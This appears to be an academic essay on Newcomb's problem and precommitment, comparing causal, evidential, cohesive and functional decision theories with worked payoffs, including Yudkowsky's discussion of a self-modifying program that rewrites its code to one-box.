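But the moral doesn't by itself imply that a rational agent who heard of the game early would make herself a one-boxer. The rewards for irrationality would give her a reason to do so only if she could still influence the prediction. Burgess, Yudkowsky and Meacham all add that premise. Burgess and Yudkowsky draw the conclusion for a causal decision theorist in the ordinary game, and Meacham draws it for an evidential decision theorist in a game with transparent boxes.

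Lewis also prefers to say that the predictor has "pre-rewarded" irrationality, because "rewarded" suggests that the one-boxer's irrationality brings her the money. No million was available to the two-boxers when they chose, so they "never were given any choice about whether to have a million".

An agent who could have bound herself to one box on Monday can't excuse her poverty by saying she had no choice about whether to have a million, because she did have that choice, or very nearly. If she passed it up and then took both boxes on Wednesday, she was right to take both, but by the standard of her own theory her poverty is her own fault.

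### Whether one-boxers can accept the moral

Lewis asks whether everyone should accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, or only people who already favour two boxes. If one-boxers had to accept it, they could no longer taunt anyone, because they would be admitting that a predictor could do the same to them. Lewis concludes, with regret, that one-boxers can consistently reject it.

To show this, he imagines that the predictor changes sides. From now on, the predictor leaves a million just when he expects the subject to make the choice that the *evidential* rule condemns, whichever that is. If it condemns neither, he leaves nothing. He is as good at predicting as ever, and the subject knows it. By the evidential rule, one-boxing is better if it makes the million more probable by over 0.001, so there are three possibilities:

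| How much more probable the million is if she takes one box | What the evidential rule condemns | What the predictor's policy implies |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.001 | One-boxing | The million is nearly certain if she takes one box and nearly certain to be absent if she takes both |
| Exactly 0.001 | Neither | There is no million whatever she does |
| More than 0.001 | Two-boxing | The million is nearly certain if she takes both boxes and nearly certain to be absent if she takes one |

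In every row the last column contradicts the first, so the predictor can't carry out his new policy. If he convincingly announces that he will pre-reward a choice, that choice becomes good news, and the evidential rule recommends it. The causal rule still recommends two-boxing, because even if he announces $1 million for one-boxers, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

Someone suggested to Lewis that the new game is possible after all. The subject might be certain that she will do whatever the evidential rule recommends, infer that there is no million for her, and take both boxes. She then gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the probability of the million given that she one-boxes is undefined, and the contradiction in the first row disappears. Lewis replied that if she is certain what she will do, she is no longer deliberating.

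Lewis calls the result a standoff, in which two-boxers and one-boxers can go on disagreeing about whether the one-boxers' money proves anything.

### When the boxes are transparent

Gibbard and Harper describe a variant of Newcomb's problem that looks harder for one-boxers to dismiss. In the variant, which Greene quotes, the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Meacham retells it with two transparent boxes. The predictor has put a million dollars in the first box if he expected the agent to take only that one, and she can see whether the money is there.

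Whatever she sees in the boxes, taking both gets her $1,000 more. The correlation between choices and predictions gives her no further evidence about the contents, so the evidential rule now recommends taking both, as the causal rule does. A good predictor foresees this, so followers of both theories tend to leave with $1,000. People who would take only the first box whatever they saw tend to leave with $1 million, and they can press the charge of poverty against evidentialists and causalists alike.

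(Meacham has to exclude some players. If someone would take both boxes on seeing the million and only the first on seeing it empty, no prediction about her could be correct. If she would do the reverse, either prediction would come true, and he assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty.)

This is consistent with Lewis's proof, even though everyone knows that the predictor now rewards in advance a choice that is irrational by the evidential rule. Lewis's proof is about what the subject expects while she is choosing. In the transparent game, the evidential decision theorist expects one-boxers to do better only until she looks. After that, she knows what is in the box, and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

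So before she looks, she has a use for a binding device. She expects to take both boxes, unlike in the ordinary game, and would pay up to $979,000 to stop herself if the predictor is 99% accurate.

Evidentialists can also answer the taunt without mentioning binding. In the dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, Erica knew that her left box was empty and took $1,000, while Fred knew that his held the million. Erica says that two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She and Fred had different evidence, so his greater wealth doesn't show that she was irrational. Chloe took both boxes without knowing what was inside. Erica had faced the same choice in that game, and she thinks that Chloe's poverty does count against her.

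Erica's criterion may exclude more than she wants. One agent may be nearly sure she will take both boxes, and another nearly sure she will take only one. They assign different probabilities to the opaque box being full, so by that criterion they don't face the same choice either. Erica could reply that they start with the same probabilities and diverge only as they make up their minds, but then she needs to explain why we should compare them at the start.

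### The Binding Principle

In an example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Eve loses Eden by accepting infinitely many pieces of apple. They say that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in situations like hers. Meacham generalizes this into what he calls the Binding Principle: if a decision theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. Arntzenius and his colleagues don't state the principle, but they confirmed to Meacham that he had understood them correctly.

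The principle needs one restriction, because some rules give terrible advice only to people who can't bind themselves, and under the principle that advice wouldn't count against them. An example is a rule that tells an agent to maximise expected utility if she can bind herself and to minimise it if she can't. Meacham suggests restricting the principle to rules whose advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, desires and options.

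The principle seems at first to let a causal decision theorist answer the charge of poverty. In the game where the predictor examines her on Tuesday, she ends up poor only if she couldn't bind herself on Monday, so her poverty doesn't count against her theory.

Binding also helps her in a different case. A man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city weeks ago by reliably predicting where he would go. Whichever city he expects to go to, the causal rule favours the other. In Reed Richter's longer version, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. As he approaches either city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there and turns back. He walks to and fro for four hours, tired and thirsty, and then heads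 for whichever city is nearer. If he could bind himself to keep walking in one direction, he would arrive after an hour and spend the other four in a tavern.

But evidential decision theorists can use the same excuse. In the transparent game, an evidential decision theorist who can bind herself does it before she looks, and gets the million. Meacham takes another example from a 2008 paper by Arntzenius. The Yankees play the Red Sox in ten baseball games and have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

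A causal decision theorist ignores the predictor, since nothing he says affects the game, and always bets on the Yankees. She can expect to win nine times and lose once, for a profit of $7. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7. If she could bind herself before hearing from the predictor, she would commit to the Yankees and do as well as the causal decision theorist.

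### A prediction made before she was born

So far, neither theory is at fault under the principle. To separate them, Meacham describes a game in which binding doesn't help the causal decision theorist, because the predictor finishes his work before she is born. She never has a causal reason to bind herself, and she ends up with $1,000. An evidential decision theorist still takes one box and gets the million.

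If the agent hears of each game before it starts, the typical results are:

| | Evidential, can't bind | Evidential, can bind | Causal, can't bind | Causal, can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, predictor examines her on Tuesday | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Transparent boxes, predictor examines her on Tuesday | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ten baseball bets | −$7 | $7 | $7 | $7 |
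| Opaque box, prediction made before her birth | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If we ignore the Binding Principle, each theory makes its followers poor in some games, so the charge of poverty favours neither. If we accept it, we look only at the columns for agents who can bind themselves, and there the causal decision theorist does worse in one game and better in none. So if we excuse Eve by this principle, two-boxers lose their best counterexamples to the taunt.

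Someone might try to build a matching case against evidential decision theory, using an agent who has always known what is in the box and so had no earlier chance to bind herself. She takes both boxes and ends up poor whether she can bind herself or not. Meacham replies that poverty counts against a theory only if its followers can expect ahead of time that one act would make them richer, and then choose another. Someone who has always known that her box is empty never expects to get rich by one-boxing.

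A causal decision theorist could say something similar about the prediction made before her birth. According to Lewis, one-boxers are impressed by the indicative conditional "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", which may well be true, while two-boxers are impressed by the counterfactual that they would be $1,000 poorer if they took only one. The causal decision theorist in Meacham's game accepts the indicative all her life, but she never thinks that she *would* be richer for taking one box. His test therefore counts against her only if we read it as a one-boxer would.

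By the causal decision theorist's own theory, the game in which the prediction came before she was born is less embarrassing than the ordinary one. Brian Skyrms asked whether a decision rule would recommend itself if an agent used it to choose which rule to follow. In the ordinary game, on Monday, with the examination still ahead, the causal rule would recommend a rule that one-boxes. If the prediction came before she was born, the causal rule recommends itself, because no rule she could adopt would put the money in the box. So binding gives her the million in the ordinary game, where she would otherwise have reason to regret her theory. It fails when the prediction came before her birth, but she has no such reason for regret in that game.

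That won't satisfy a one-boxer, who will point out that the two-boxer is still poor. The two-boxer then has to go back to Gibbard and Harper's moral, which binding has not made more convincing.

### Mixed acts, and Meacham's case against the principle

Meacham himself rejects the Binding Principle. He compares it with an earlier attempt to use mixed acts to protect causal decision theory from Death in Damascus. In a mixed act, a person lets a chance device determine what they do, for example by going to Damascus if a coin lands heads and to Aleppo if tails. If the man can do this, and Death can't predict the coin, he has a 50% chance of surviving and his decision is no longer unstable.

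Meacham finds it implausible to excuse the causal rule's instability on the grounds that it arises only for people without access to mixed acts. The coin gives the man options he lacked before, and Death can no longer foresee where he will go. He is now in a different and much better situation, and the rule's performance there has no bearing on its performance in the original one. Omniscience would be desirable too, Meacham remarks, but we can't ignore a rule's bad consequences for people who aren't omniscient.

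He thinks the same is true of binding. If we complain that a theory leads Eve to disaster and someone answers that she would be fine if she could bind herself, they are saying only that she would be fine in a different situation.

There is a more plausible claim nearby, which Meacham accepts. If *no* decision rule can avoid a bad result without binding, then it isn't a fault in any particular rule that it can't. But he argues that this doesn't rescue the standard theories, because other rules do avoid the results in question. His own example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. Let R be a comprehensive strategy, P₀ the agent's initial probabilities, and u₀ the values she initially gives to the ways the world might turn out, w₁, w₂ and so on. Then

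CoEU(R) = Σᵢ P₀(wᵢ : R) · u₀(wᵢ)

The colon stands for either a conditional probability or its causal counterpart, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and makes the present choice that is part of it. She doesn't need a device, willpower or even an earlier plan. Eve may stop after some finite number of pieces, because the highest-valued strategies are ones on which she stops.

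People have objected that an agent should act on her current beliefs rather than her initial ones. Meacham answers that a strategy already takes account of what she has learned, since it can prescribe different acts for different beliefs. If the objection is that her act isn't the best one by her current beliefs, he thinks it assumes that the standard theory is right.

Cohesive theory has odd results of its own, as he admits. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere in her local bar but believes that she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink once she is there. In the transparent game, the evidential version recommends taking only the first box whatever the agent sees. If the predictor has made a rare mistake and left that box empty, she still leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

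Meacham also says that cohesive theories escape the charge of poverty, but this seems too generous to the causal version. If that version prescribes the acts that a causal decision theorist would have bound herself to, it prescribes two-boxing when the prediction was made before her birth, which leaves her as poor as ordinary causal decision theory would.

### What a defender of the principle could say

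A defender could answer that the principle does more than change the subject, because it helps explain why Eve lost Eden. If we keep her decision rule and give her the option of binding herself, she stays in the Garden. That is some evidence that she lost Eden because she lacked an option, and not because her rule misranked the options she had. We often reason this way about ignorance. If someone takes a bet at excellent odds and loses, we don't blame her decision theory, even though a different rule would have happened to save her money.

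The comparison is imperfect, because the unlucky gambler couldn't foresee her loss and Eve can. Meacham could also reverse the test. If Eve keeps the same options but follows cohesive decision theory, she can stay in the Garden too. Her loss depends on both her options and her decision rule, and neither test shows which is at fault.

A more promising reply is to question how much cohesive theory achieves. Wherever Eve stops, the theory permits her to refuse a piece of apple that would have left her better off, whatever she did about the others. A causal decision theorist will think this is bad advice and that Eve has no further reason to take it. If so, each rule has a counterintuitive result in this case, and we have to decide which is worse. This is compatible with Meacham's conclusion, since he counts the disasters against the standard theories but allows that one of those theories may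 still be the best we have.

None of this helps when the prediction was made before the agent's birth, since she can then have any binding device and still end up poor. The causal decision theorist might appeal to the claim that Meacham accepts, and say that no rule could have avoided this result because no rule could have caused the money to be in the box. One-boxers will answer that many people do avoid it by taking one box. The two sides disagree about what it means to avoid a result, which returns them to the standoff that Lewis described.

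### Judging decision theories by success

Greene thinks there is something important in the taunt, but that evidential decision theorists are the wrong people to make it. Their success doesn't generalise, since they get rich when the box is opaque but stay poor when it is transparent. Greene is looking for a "success-first" theory, whose followers get rich in both games and also do well in others.

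Greene wants to assess decision theories by looking at the results first and working out the principles afterwards, on the model of Thomas Schelling's work on coordination. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either word, and picking at random wins half the time. Real people do much better, because most of them say "heads". Schelling concluded that in such games "the best rule to be found, whatever its rationalization, is consequently a rational rule".

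An obvious worry is that results depend on luck and on whether the agent's beliefs are true, while rationality is supposed to depend only on what she believes. Greene's solution is to imagine a situation in which everything relevant that the agent believes about her own situation is true, and work out how well people would do in it on average. If she thinks the predictor is 99% accurate, we suppose that he is. Among a thousand people in the transparent game who would take only the first box whatever they saw, about 990 will find it full, so they will average $990,000. A thousand evidential or causal decision theorists in the same game will average $11,000.

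The result still depends on what the imagined experiment varies and what it holds fixed:

| What the experiment varies | What happens to the prediction | Better with an opaque box | Better with transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, to find what it causes | Stays fixed | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| The act, to find what it is correlated with | Varies with the act if the box is opaque | One box | Two boxes |
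| The decision theory, to find what it causes | Varies with the theory | One box | One box |

The rows correspond to causal decision theory, evidential decision theory and the kind of theory Greene favours. Defenders of all three can claim to care about success. A two-boxer who wants to know what her choice will achieve will look at the first row, and she succeeds by that measure. Greene accepts that the disagreement is about which thing to vary, so an appeal to success can't settle it without a further argument for evaluating theories rather than acts. Gauthier and Parfit disagree over a similar question.

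Greene had offered such an argument in *Rationality and Success* (2013). Under standard decision theory, agents should choose what is best at the moment of decision, and Greene regards this as a bias towards the present that makes people less successful than they need to be. He proposes inceptive maximization instead, which recommends following the plan that would have maximised expected value at the beginning. It is closely related to Meacham's cohesive theory, and as with that theory, much depends on when the beginning was. If the prediction came before it, then on a causal reading no plan could have affected what is in the box. Varying the agent's decision theory wouldn't change the prediction either, so the causal experiment in the bottom row would favour two boxes after all.

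Greene also argues that a success-based account of rationality can explain and predict what people do. In transparent games, people who follow a success-first theory keep getting good results, while those who follow the standard theory keep getting bad ones. Given enough time and enough variety in their circumstances, people should therefore gradually adopt success-first theories. They may well do so, but Gibbard and Harper would expect this too, since more people will presumably become irrational if predictors reward irrationality richly for long enough.

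## Binding oneself in general, before any predictor is known

In the standard problem, the player first hears of the game after the predictor has studied her, when no contract can help. But she could have prepared years earlier, without expecting the game, by making herself someone who takes one box in any Newcomb problem. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding. It would influence any predictor who examined her after the change, even if she never learned of it.

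How much this is worth depends on how likely such a game is. Let n be the probability that she will someday play against a predictor who has yet to examine her, and m the probability that she will play against one for whom the cut-off has already passed. If the predictor is 99% accurate and binding herself costs c, then

gain = n × $979,000 − m × $1,000 − c

If n is one in a million and m is negligible, pre-emptive binding is worth about 98 cents before subtracting the effort and expense. To bind herself, a person might need hypnosis or years of practice at ignoring her second thoughts, and few people would go to that trouble for 98 cents. So a causal decision theorist who never bound herself may have made no mistake, even if she later meets a predictor and gets $1,000.

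Two philosophical proposals would avoid most of this burden. Spohn suggests that a rational person may already be committed to one box, and Yudkowsky suggests that a computer program could bind itself with almost no effort.

### Spohn's early decision

Schwarz cites Spohn as endorsing pre-emptive binding. Spohn does conclude that causal decision theorists should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976 and accepted Gibbard and Harper's answer to the objection that two-boxers end up poorer, but that answer came to sound "self-pitying" to him.

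His argument uses graphs in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In the usual graph of Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the agent's act each have an arrow to the payout but none to each other. Causal decision theory therefore treats the act as independent of the prediction, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

Spohn thinks this graph leaves out the decision. Before a person acts, she is in a state of mind made up of beliefs, desires and an intention, and that state causes the act. It can also have other effects, such as the facial expressions and gestures that often reveal people's intentions. Spohn calls a graph that includes the decision "reflexive".

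Suppose the agent decides early enough for the predictor to detect her decision. Then the decision causes both the prediction and the act. If she decides on one box, the predictor fills it, and she later takes it. If she decides on two, he leaves the opaque box empty. Deciding on one box has better effects, so causal decision theory recommends it. (Ellery Eells had drawn a different graph in 1982, in which an unknown earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision. The decision then has no effect on the prediction, and an agent who knows her own mind should take both boxes.)

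So far, this is an argument about an early decision. Spohn also wants a graph that recommends the act of one-boxing, and he gets it by removing the decision from the reflexive graph:

1. When we remove a common cause, its two effects are still correlated, so the simpler graph needs an arrow between them.
2. Normally that arrow would run from the earlier effect to the later one, here from the prediction to the act.
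3. An agent who is choosing an act cuts all the arrows that lead into it, because she is going to settle it herself. This would delete the new arrow, and two-boxing would win again.
4. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, even though the prediction came first. It survives the cut, and one-boxing has the higher expected utility.

The arrow only reflects the decision's influence on both the act and the prediction; he doesn't believe in backward causation. He draws it this way because he thinks the decision's effects should count equally whether they come before or after the act.

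This seems right as a way of evaluating the decision. But it assigns the value of the decision to the act, and the two can differ in value, as Spohn's own example shows. In it, the desire to smoke causes lung cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. Spohn says that a rational person should then not have the desire, and so should not smoke. A causal decision theorist can agree that the desire is worth avoiding. But refusing a cigarette won't protect someone who already has the desire, because the desire itself causes the cancer.

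Spohn accepts something similar about Kavka's toxin puzzle. He says that if you are still undecided at midnight, the only rational decision afterwards is not to drink the toxin. To win the money, you must already have decided to drink it, and for Spohn being decided includes refusing to reconsider. This is close to what Arntzenius and colleagues describe as making oneself follow a plan unreflectively.

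The player who gets no warning seems to have made no early decision. Spohn replies that she may have been "committed to one-box all along" and merely discovers this when she deliberates. He compares the commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you have probably held for years without considering the question. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

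So Schwarz's reading is only partly right. Spohn's argument requires the agent to be committed already when the predictor examines her, which is what pre-emptive binding would achieve. But Spohn says she is committed "simply by being rational" and describes no act of binding.

Without such an act, it is hard to see where the commitment comes from. Your belief about polar bears follows from your other beliefs about bears and Africa. But if an ordinary causal decision theorist looks for a similar commitment about the boxes, she will find that her other beliefs and desires have always supported taking both. She would find a commitment to one box only if she had changed something about herself earlier, or if one-boxing were already the rational choice, which the argument is supposed to show. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding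 non-causal knowledge to the causal model.

### The program that rewrites itself at seven o'clock

If the commitment has to come from an earlier change, an agent that can easily change itself has an advantage. Yudkowsky argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that an AI with free access to its own source code has "a cheap method of precommitment". A program that two-boxes will rewrite itself to one-box if it considers in advance that it might face Newcomb's problem. The change takes only a few lines of code, so even a gain of 98 cents makes it worthwhile.

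Yudkowsky describes a program choosing between two acts. It can leave its decision algorithm as it is, or add a clause that makes it take one box in Newcomb's problem and follow the causal rule everywhere else. If a predictor will read the code afterwards, adding the clause causes him to fill the box. The new algorithm is therefore better by the standards of the old one.

What exactly should the clause say? Consider a program that rewrites itself at seven o'clock and doesn't know whether its future predictor has already read its code. Let x be the probability that a predictor who read the code before seven expects one-boxing. With a 99% predictor, the expected results are:

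| What the program writes | If he reads the code after seven | If he read it before seven |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | $11,000 | xM + $1,000 |
| Always take one box | $990,000 | xM |
| Take one box if he read the code after seven, and otherwise both | $990,000 | xM + $1,000 |

The program does best by writing the clause in the bottom row, the exception that the program in Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives its successor. Let e be the probability that the reading came before seven. The clause gains e × $1,000 over always taking one box, or $500 if the two times are equally likely, and (1 − e) × $979,000 over always taking both.

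This assumes that the program can write such an exception and can later tell when the reading took place. If it could choose only between always taking one box and always taking both, it would choose one box unless e were above about 99.9%. The exception is therefore a refinement, but a program that follows the causal rule and can add it with no downside has no reason to leave it out.

The program has no more influence over a predictor who reads the code at 6:59 than the agent has over one who foresaw her contract, so it treats x as fixed and keeps the exception. Someone who favours one-boxing will find the exception self-defeating, since a good predictor who reads the code at that time can foresee the exception and leave the box empty.

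### Functional, disposition-based and cohesive theories

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, has no such exception. Under this theory, an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that would lead to the best results, supposing that everything else that depends on that output changes with it. A predictor who forecasts her choice by working through her procedure will get the same output she does, so if it is "one box", he will have put the million in. She should therefore one-box under this theory, whether he made his prediction at 6:59 or at 7:01.

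The typical results, for a predictor who can foresee the rewrite, are:

| | He reads the code after seven | He read it before seven |
|---|---|---|
| The causal program, if it never rewrites itself | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The successor that the causal program writes | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| A successor that follows functional decision theory | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

(If the earlier predictor had looked only at the old program's way of choosing and had missed the rewrite, his forecast wouldn't depend on the new procedure. Functional decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes as well.)

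Causal decision theorists who could change their own decision rule would adopt one that agrees with functional decision theory about examinations the predictor makes after the change and disagrees about those it made before. So it is a mistake to say that they would turn themselves into functional decision theorists. Yudkowsky makes a more careful claim about timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory. He says that a causal agent that can modify itself will choose to imitate a timeless one "on a large class of problems".

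Functional decision theory has an obvious attraction for the human player who got no warning, since it recommends taking one box whether or not she ever bound herself. Schwarz explains how one might arrive at theories of this kind. We first imagine an agent who blindly makes the choices that successful agents are disposed to make, and then notice that she could make those choices deliberately, because successful agents are disposed to make them. He places three theories in this family: functional decision theory, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and Meacham's cohesive theory.

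Disposition-based theories assess whether dispositions are rational before they assess acts. Unlike resolute choice, they give the agent a reason to one-box that doesn't depend on having formed a plan. But they need the premise, which Parfit rejects, that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having.

In cohesive decision theory, what an agent should do depends on which probabilities count as her initial ones. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first probabilities she happened to have. He prefers the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence, or those an ideal person in her situation would start with.

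He also gives a version that can be calculated from her present state of mind. Let P be her current probabilities, u her current values, and P₁, P₂ and so on the initial probabilities that she thinks she might have had. A strategy R then has the value

CoEU₂(R) = Σⱼ P(Pⱼ) · Σᵢ Pⱼ(wᵢ : R) · u(wᵢ)

The inner sum is the value of the strategy given one hypothesis about the agent's initial probabilities, and the outer sum averages this value over those hypotheses. An agent can use this rule even if she has forgotten what she once believed. Meacham suggests extending the idea to strategies that coordinate the acts of different agents, as well as those of one agent at different times.

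### Newcomb's Revenge

Functional decision theorists often claim that people who follow their theory generally do better than those who follow the causal or evidential rule. Pre-emptive binding needs a similar assumption. Such binding looks like a low-risk gamble because the disposition to one-box seems to matter only in Newcomb problems, where it pays extremely well.

Schwarz denies that this is the only place where it matters. In his Newcomb's Revenge, the agent again sees a transparent box containing K and an opaque box, and she can take the opaque one or both. But here a demon has tried to find out what she would do in Newcomb's original problem. The opaque box is empty if the demon concluded that she would take one box there, and contains M if it concluded that she would take both.

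Everyone should take both boxes in Revenge, since leaving K behind earns nothing. A commenter asked whether a functional decision theorist could simply bind herself to one-box in Newcomb's problem and two-box in Revenge. She could, but the demon would still leave her opaque box empty, because of what she would do in the original problem. With perfect prediction, the results are:

| | In Newcomb's problem | In Newcomb's Revenge |
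|---|---|---|
| Disposed to one-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Disposed to two-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Let a be the probability that she will face Newcomb's problem and b the probability that she will face Revenge. The one-boxing disposition is worth aM + bK, and the two-boxing disposition is worth aK + b(M + K). One-boxing is the better disposition when a(M − K) is greater than bM, which means

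a/b > M/(M − K) ≈ 1.001

If each game has a 1% chance of occurring, the one-boxing disposition is worth $10,010 and the two-boxing disposition $10,020. A slightly higher chance of Newcomb's problem would make the one-boxing disposition worth more. That threshold hardly changes if both predictors are only 99% accurate.

Schwarz considers the two games equally far-fetched and suggests that no one knows which we are more likely to face. He concludes that, without more information about the world, we can't say which disposition would serve us better. This blocks the argument that one-boxers do better overall because they do better in Newcomb's problem. It doesn't affect the agent who hears on Monday that she will play Newcomb's game on Wednesday, because her a is close to 1 and she has no special reason to expect Revenge.

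### Is the demon unfair?

Functional decision theorists might complain that Revenge is unfair to them. Schwarz replies that it is no more unfair than the original problem, where the demon gives a million to people she believes are one-boxers. In Revenge, she gives it to people she believes are two-boxers instead.

Yudkowsky calls a problem "decision-determined" if all agents who make the same decision in it receive the same payoff, however they arrived at that decision. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, at least when the predictor makes no mistakes, but Revenge does not. In Revenge, two people can both take both boxes, and one can still receive a million dollars less because of what she would have done in a different game.

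Yudkowsky uses the test to decide when poor results count against a decision theory. In one of his examples, a superintelligence offers a parent two boxes, A with $1,000 and B with $2,000, and threatens to kill her daughter unless she picks the box that comes first alphabetically, and picks it because it comes first. Choosing A to save the child would not satisfy the superintelligence. A human parent might be unable to comply, but a self-modifying AI could add a line to its code that made it choose alphabetically between seven and eight o'clock one morning. He thinks the AI should do so, and that this casts no doubt on its usual way of deciding.

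This example also shows that fairness has little to do with whether to bind oneself. The superintelligence is plainly unfair, but the AI should still rewrite itself. A causal decision theorist considering pre-emptive binding cares about its expected effects, and a million dollars from an unfair demon is worth as much as a million from a fair one. Under Yudkowsky's test, doing badly in Revenge may not count against functional decision theory, but b still belongs in the calculation.

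### Whether trust is commoner than revenge

A better reply is that a is much larger than b. Revengeful demons are rare, but a commenter on Schwarz's post argued that we face problems like Newcomb's all the time, whenever someone judges our character to decide how far to trust us. Trustworthy people get the large benefit of being trusted and give up the small benefit of abusing that trust.

The commenter's example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who is excellent at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they arrive. Once there, she is already safe, so if she cares only about her own life and money, she should keep the $1,000 under the causal rule. The driver can foresee this, so he leaves her in the desert, and she would have been much better off as someone who pays.

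An unsigned answer, probably by Schwarz, grants that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people wanted only things like money or pleasure. But people also care about each other, their integrity and reputation, and doing the right thing. A hitchhiker who would feel terrible about cheating the man who saved her life has an ordinary reason to pay him. Her guilt acts like the penalty in a penalty contract. If cheating him would bother her more than losing $1,000, the causal rule recommends paying, and she doesn't need a new decision theory.

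This weakens the claim that everyday life is full of Newcomb problems, but it doesn't settle what a person without a conscience should do. She would have good reason to acquire one before she got lost in the desert, which would be a form of pre-emptive binding.

But someone can have a conscience without being disposed to one-box. Taking the transparent box betrays nobody, since the predictor asked for no promise and gains nothing if the agent leaves it. A decent person could pay the driver and still take both boxes. She would then do well in the desert and in Newcomb's Revenge, and badly only in Newcomb's problem. So even if situations that reward trustworthiness are a thousand times more common than demons, their frequency favours a one-boxing disposition only for people who can't become trustworthy without it.

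An agent without human feelings might be in that position. Suppose it could keep its word only by adopting a general rule to do whatever it would have wanted to commit to. The same rule would make it one-box, and every driver it might meet would count towards *a*.

### Does a decision rule recommend itself?

Choosing a general disposition is much like choosing a decision rule, so Skyrms's question of whether a rule recommends itself arises here too. In the 1982 passage that Meacham quotes, Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world" and the choice of a rule for it the "world decision problem". Whether a rule recommends itself or a rival depends on the world.

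Meacham makes the question precise with comprehensive strategies, each of which picks an act for every decision problem an agent could face. Anyone who follows a decision rule is in effect carrying out such a strategy. Given certain probabilities and values, the rule recommends itself if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest.

We shouldn't expect any rule to pass in every case. Suppose someone knows a coin landed heads but will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it. She now thinks the best strategy is always to bet on heads, but following her rule may lead her to do something else once she has forgotten. Or suppose she now cares about everyone's happiness but expects to end up caring only about money. Following her rule would then lead her to collect money, which she now considers a poor use of her life. Meacham sets these cases aside and considers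 only agents who update on their evidence in the standard way, keep the same values, and are nearly certain to follow the rule.

Even with these restrictions, he finds that neither of the standard theories always recommends itself. Evidential decision theory fails to do so when both boxes are transparent. His example for causal decision theory is Eve and the infinitely divided apple. The causal rule leads her to take every piece, even though it ranks taking only the first 100 far above taking them all.

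Newcomb's problem could serve the same purpose as long as the predictor has not yet examined the agent. But Eve's case is harder for a causal decision theorist to explain away. Gibbard and Harper can say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, whereas nobody rewards Eve for having a particular disposition, and Satan expels her for what she actually eats.

With Newcomb's problem, the answer also depends on which other problems the agent might face. If she expects only Newcomb's problem and Revenge, and neither predictor has examined her yet, the causal rule recommends a one-boxing rule when a/b is above 1.001 and recommends itself when a/b is lower. Skyrms's question therefore has no general answer that settles whether a causal decision theorist should want to be a one-boxer.

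Meacham thinks the failures give us some reason to look for another rule. If agents could bind themselves, both standard theories would recommend themselves in his examples, because their followers could choose the best strategy at the start. But he doesn't think this excuses the theories' failures when agents can't bind themselves. He says that cohesive theories recommend themselves in the right way, though his definition assumes a rule that depends only on the agent's current probabilities, values and options. The first version of cohesive theory also depends on her initial ones. The second version, CoEU₂, doesn't have this problem.

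Yudkowsky calls a decision algorithm "reflectively inconsistent" if its user wishes she had a different one, and he hopes causal decision theorists will concede that theirs is reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem. Most of them could concede this if the predictor has not yet examined them. The exception would be an agent who values her own way of thinking so highly that no bribe could make her change it, and Yudkowsky regards her consistency as trivial.

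The concession is less of a problem for a causal decision theorist than it may seem. The parent's AI is reflectively inconsistent too, since by its usual algorithm it should install a different one for an hour, and it would be right to do so. Yudkowsky would answer that the superintelligence cares how the AI chooses, while Newcomb's predictor cares only about what it chooses. But in both cases changing is a good idea because it has good effects.
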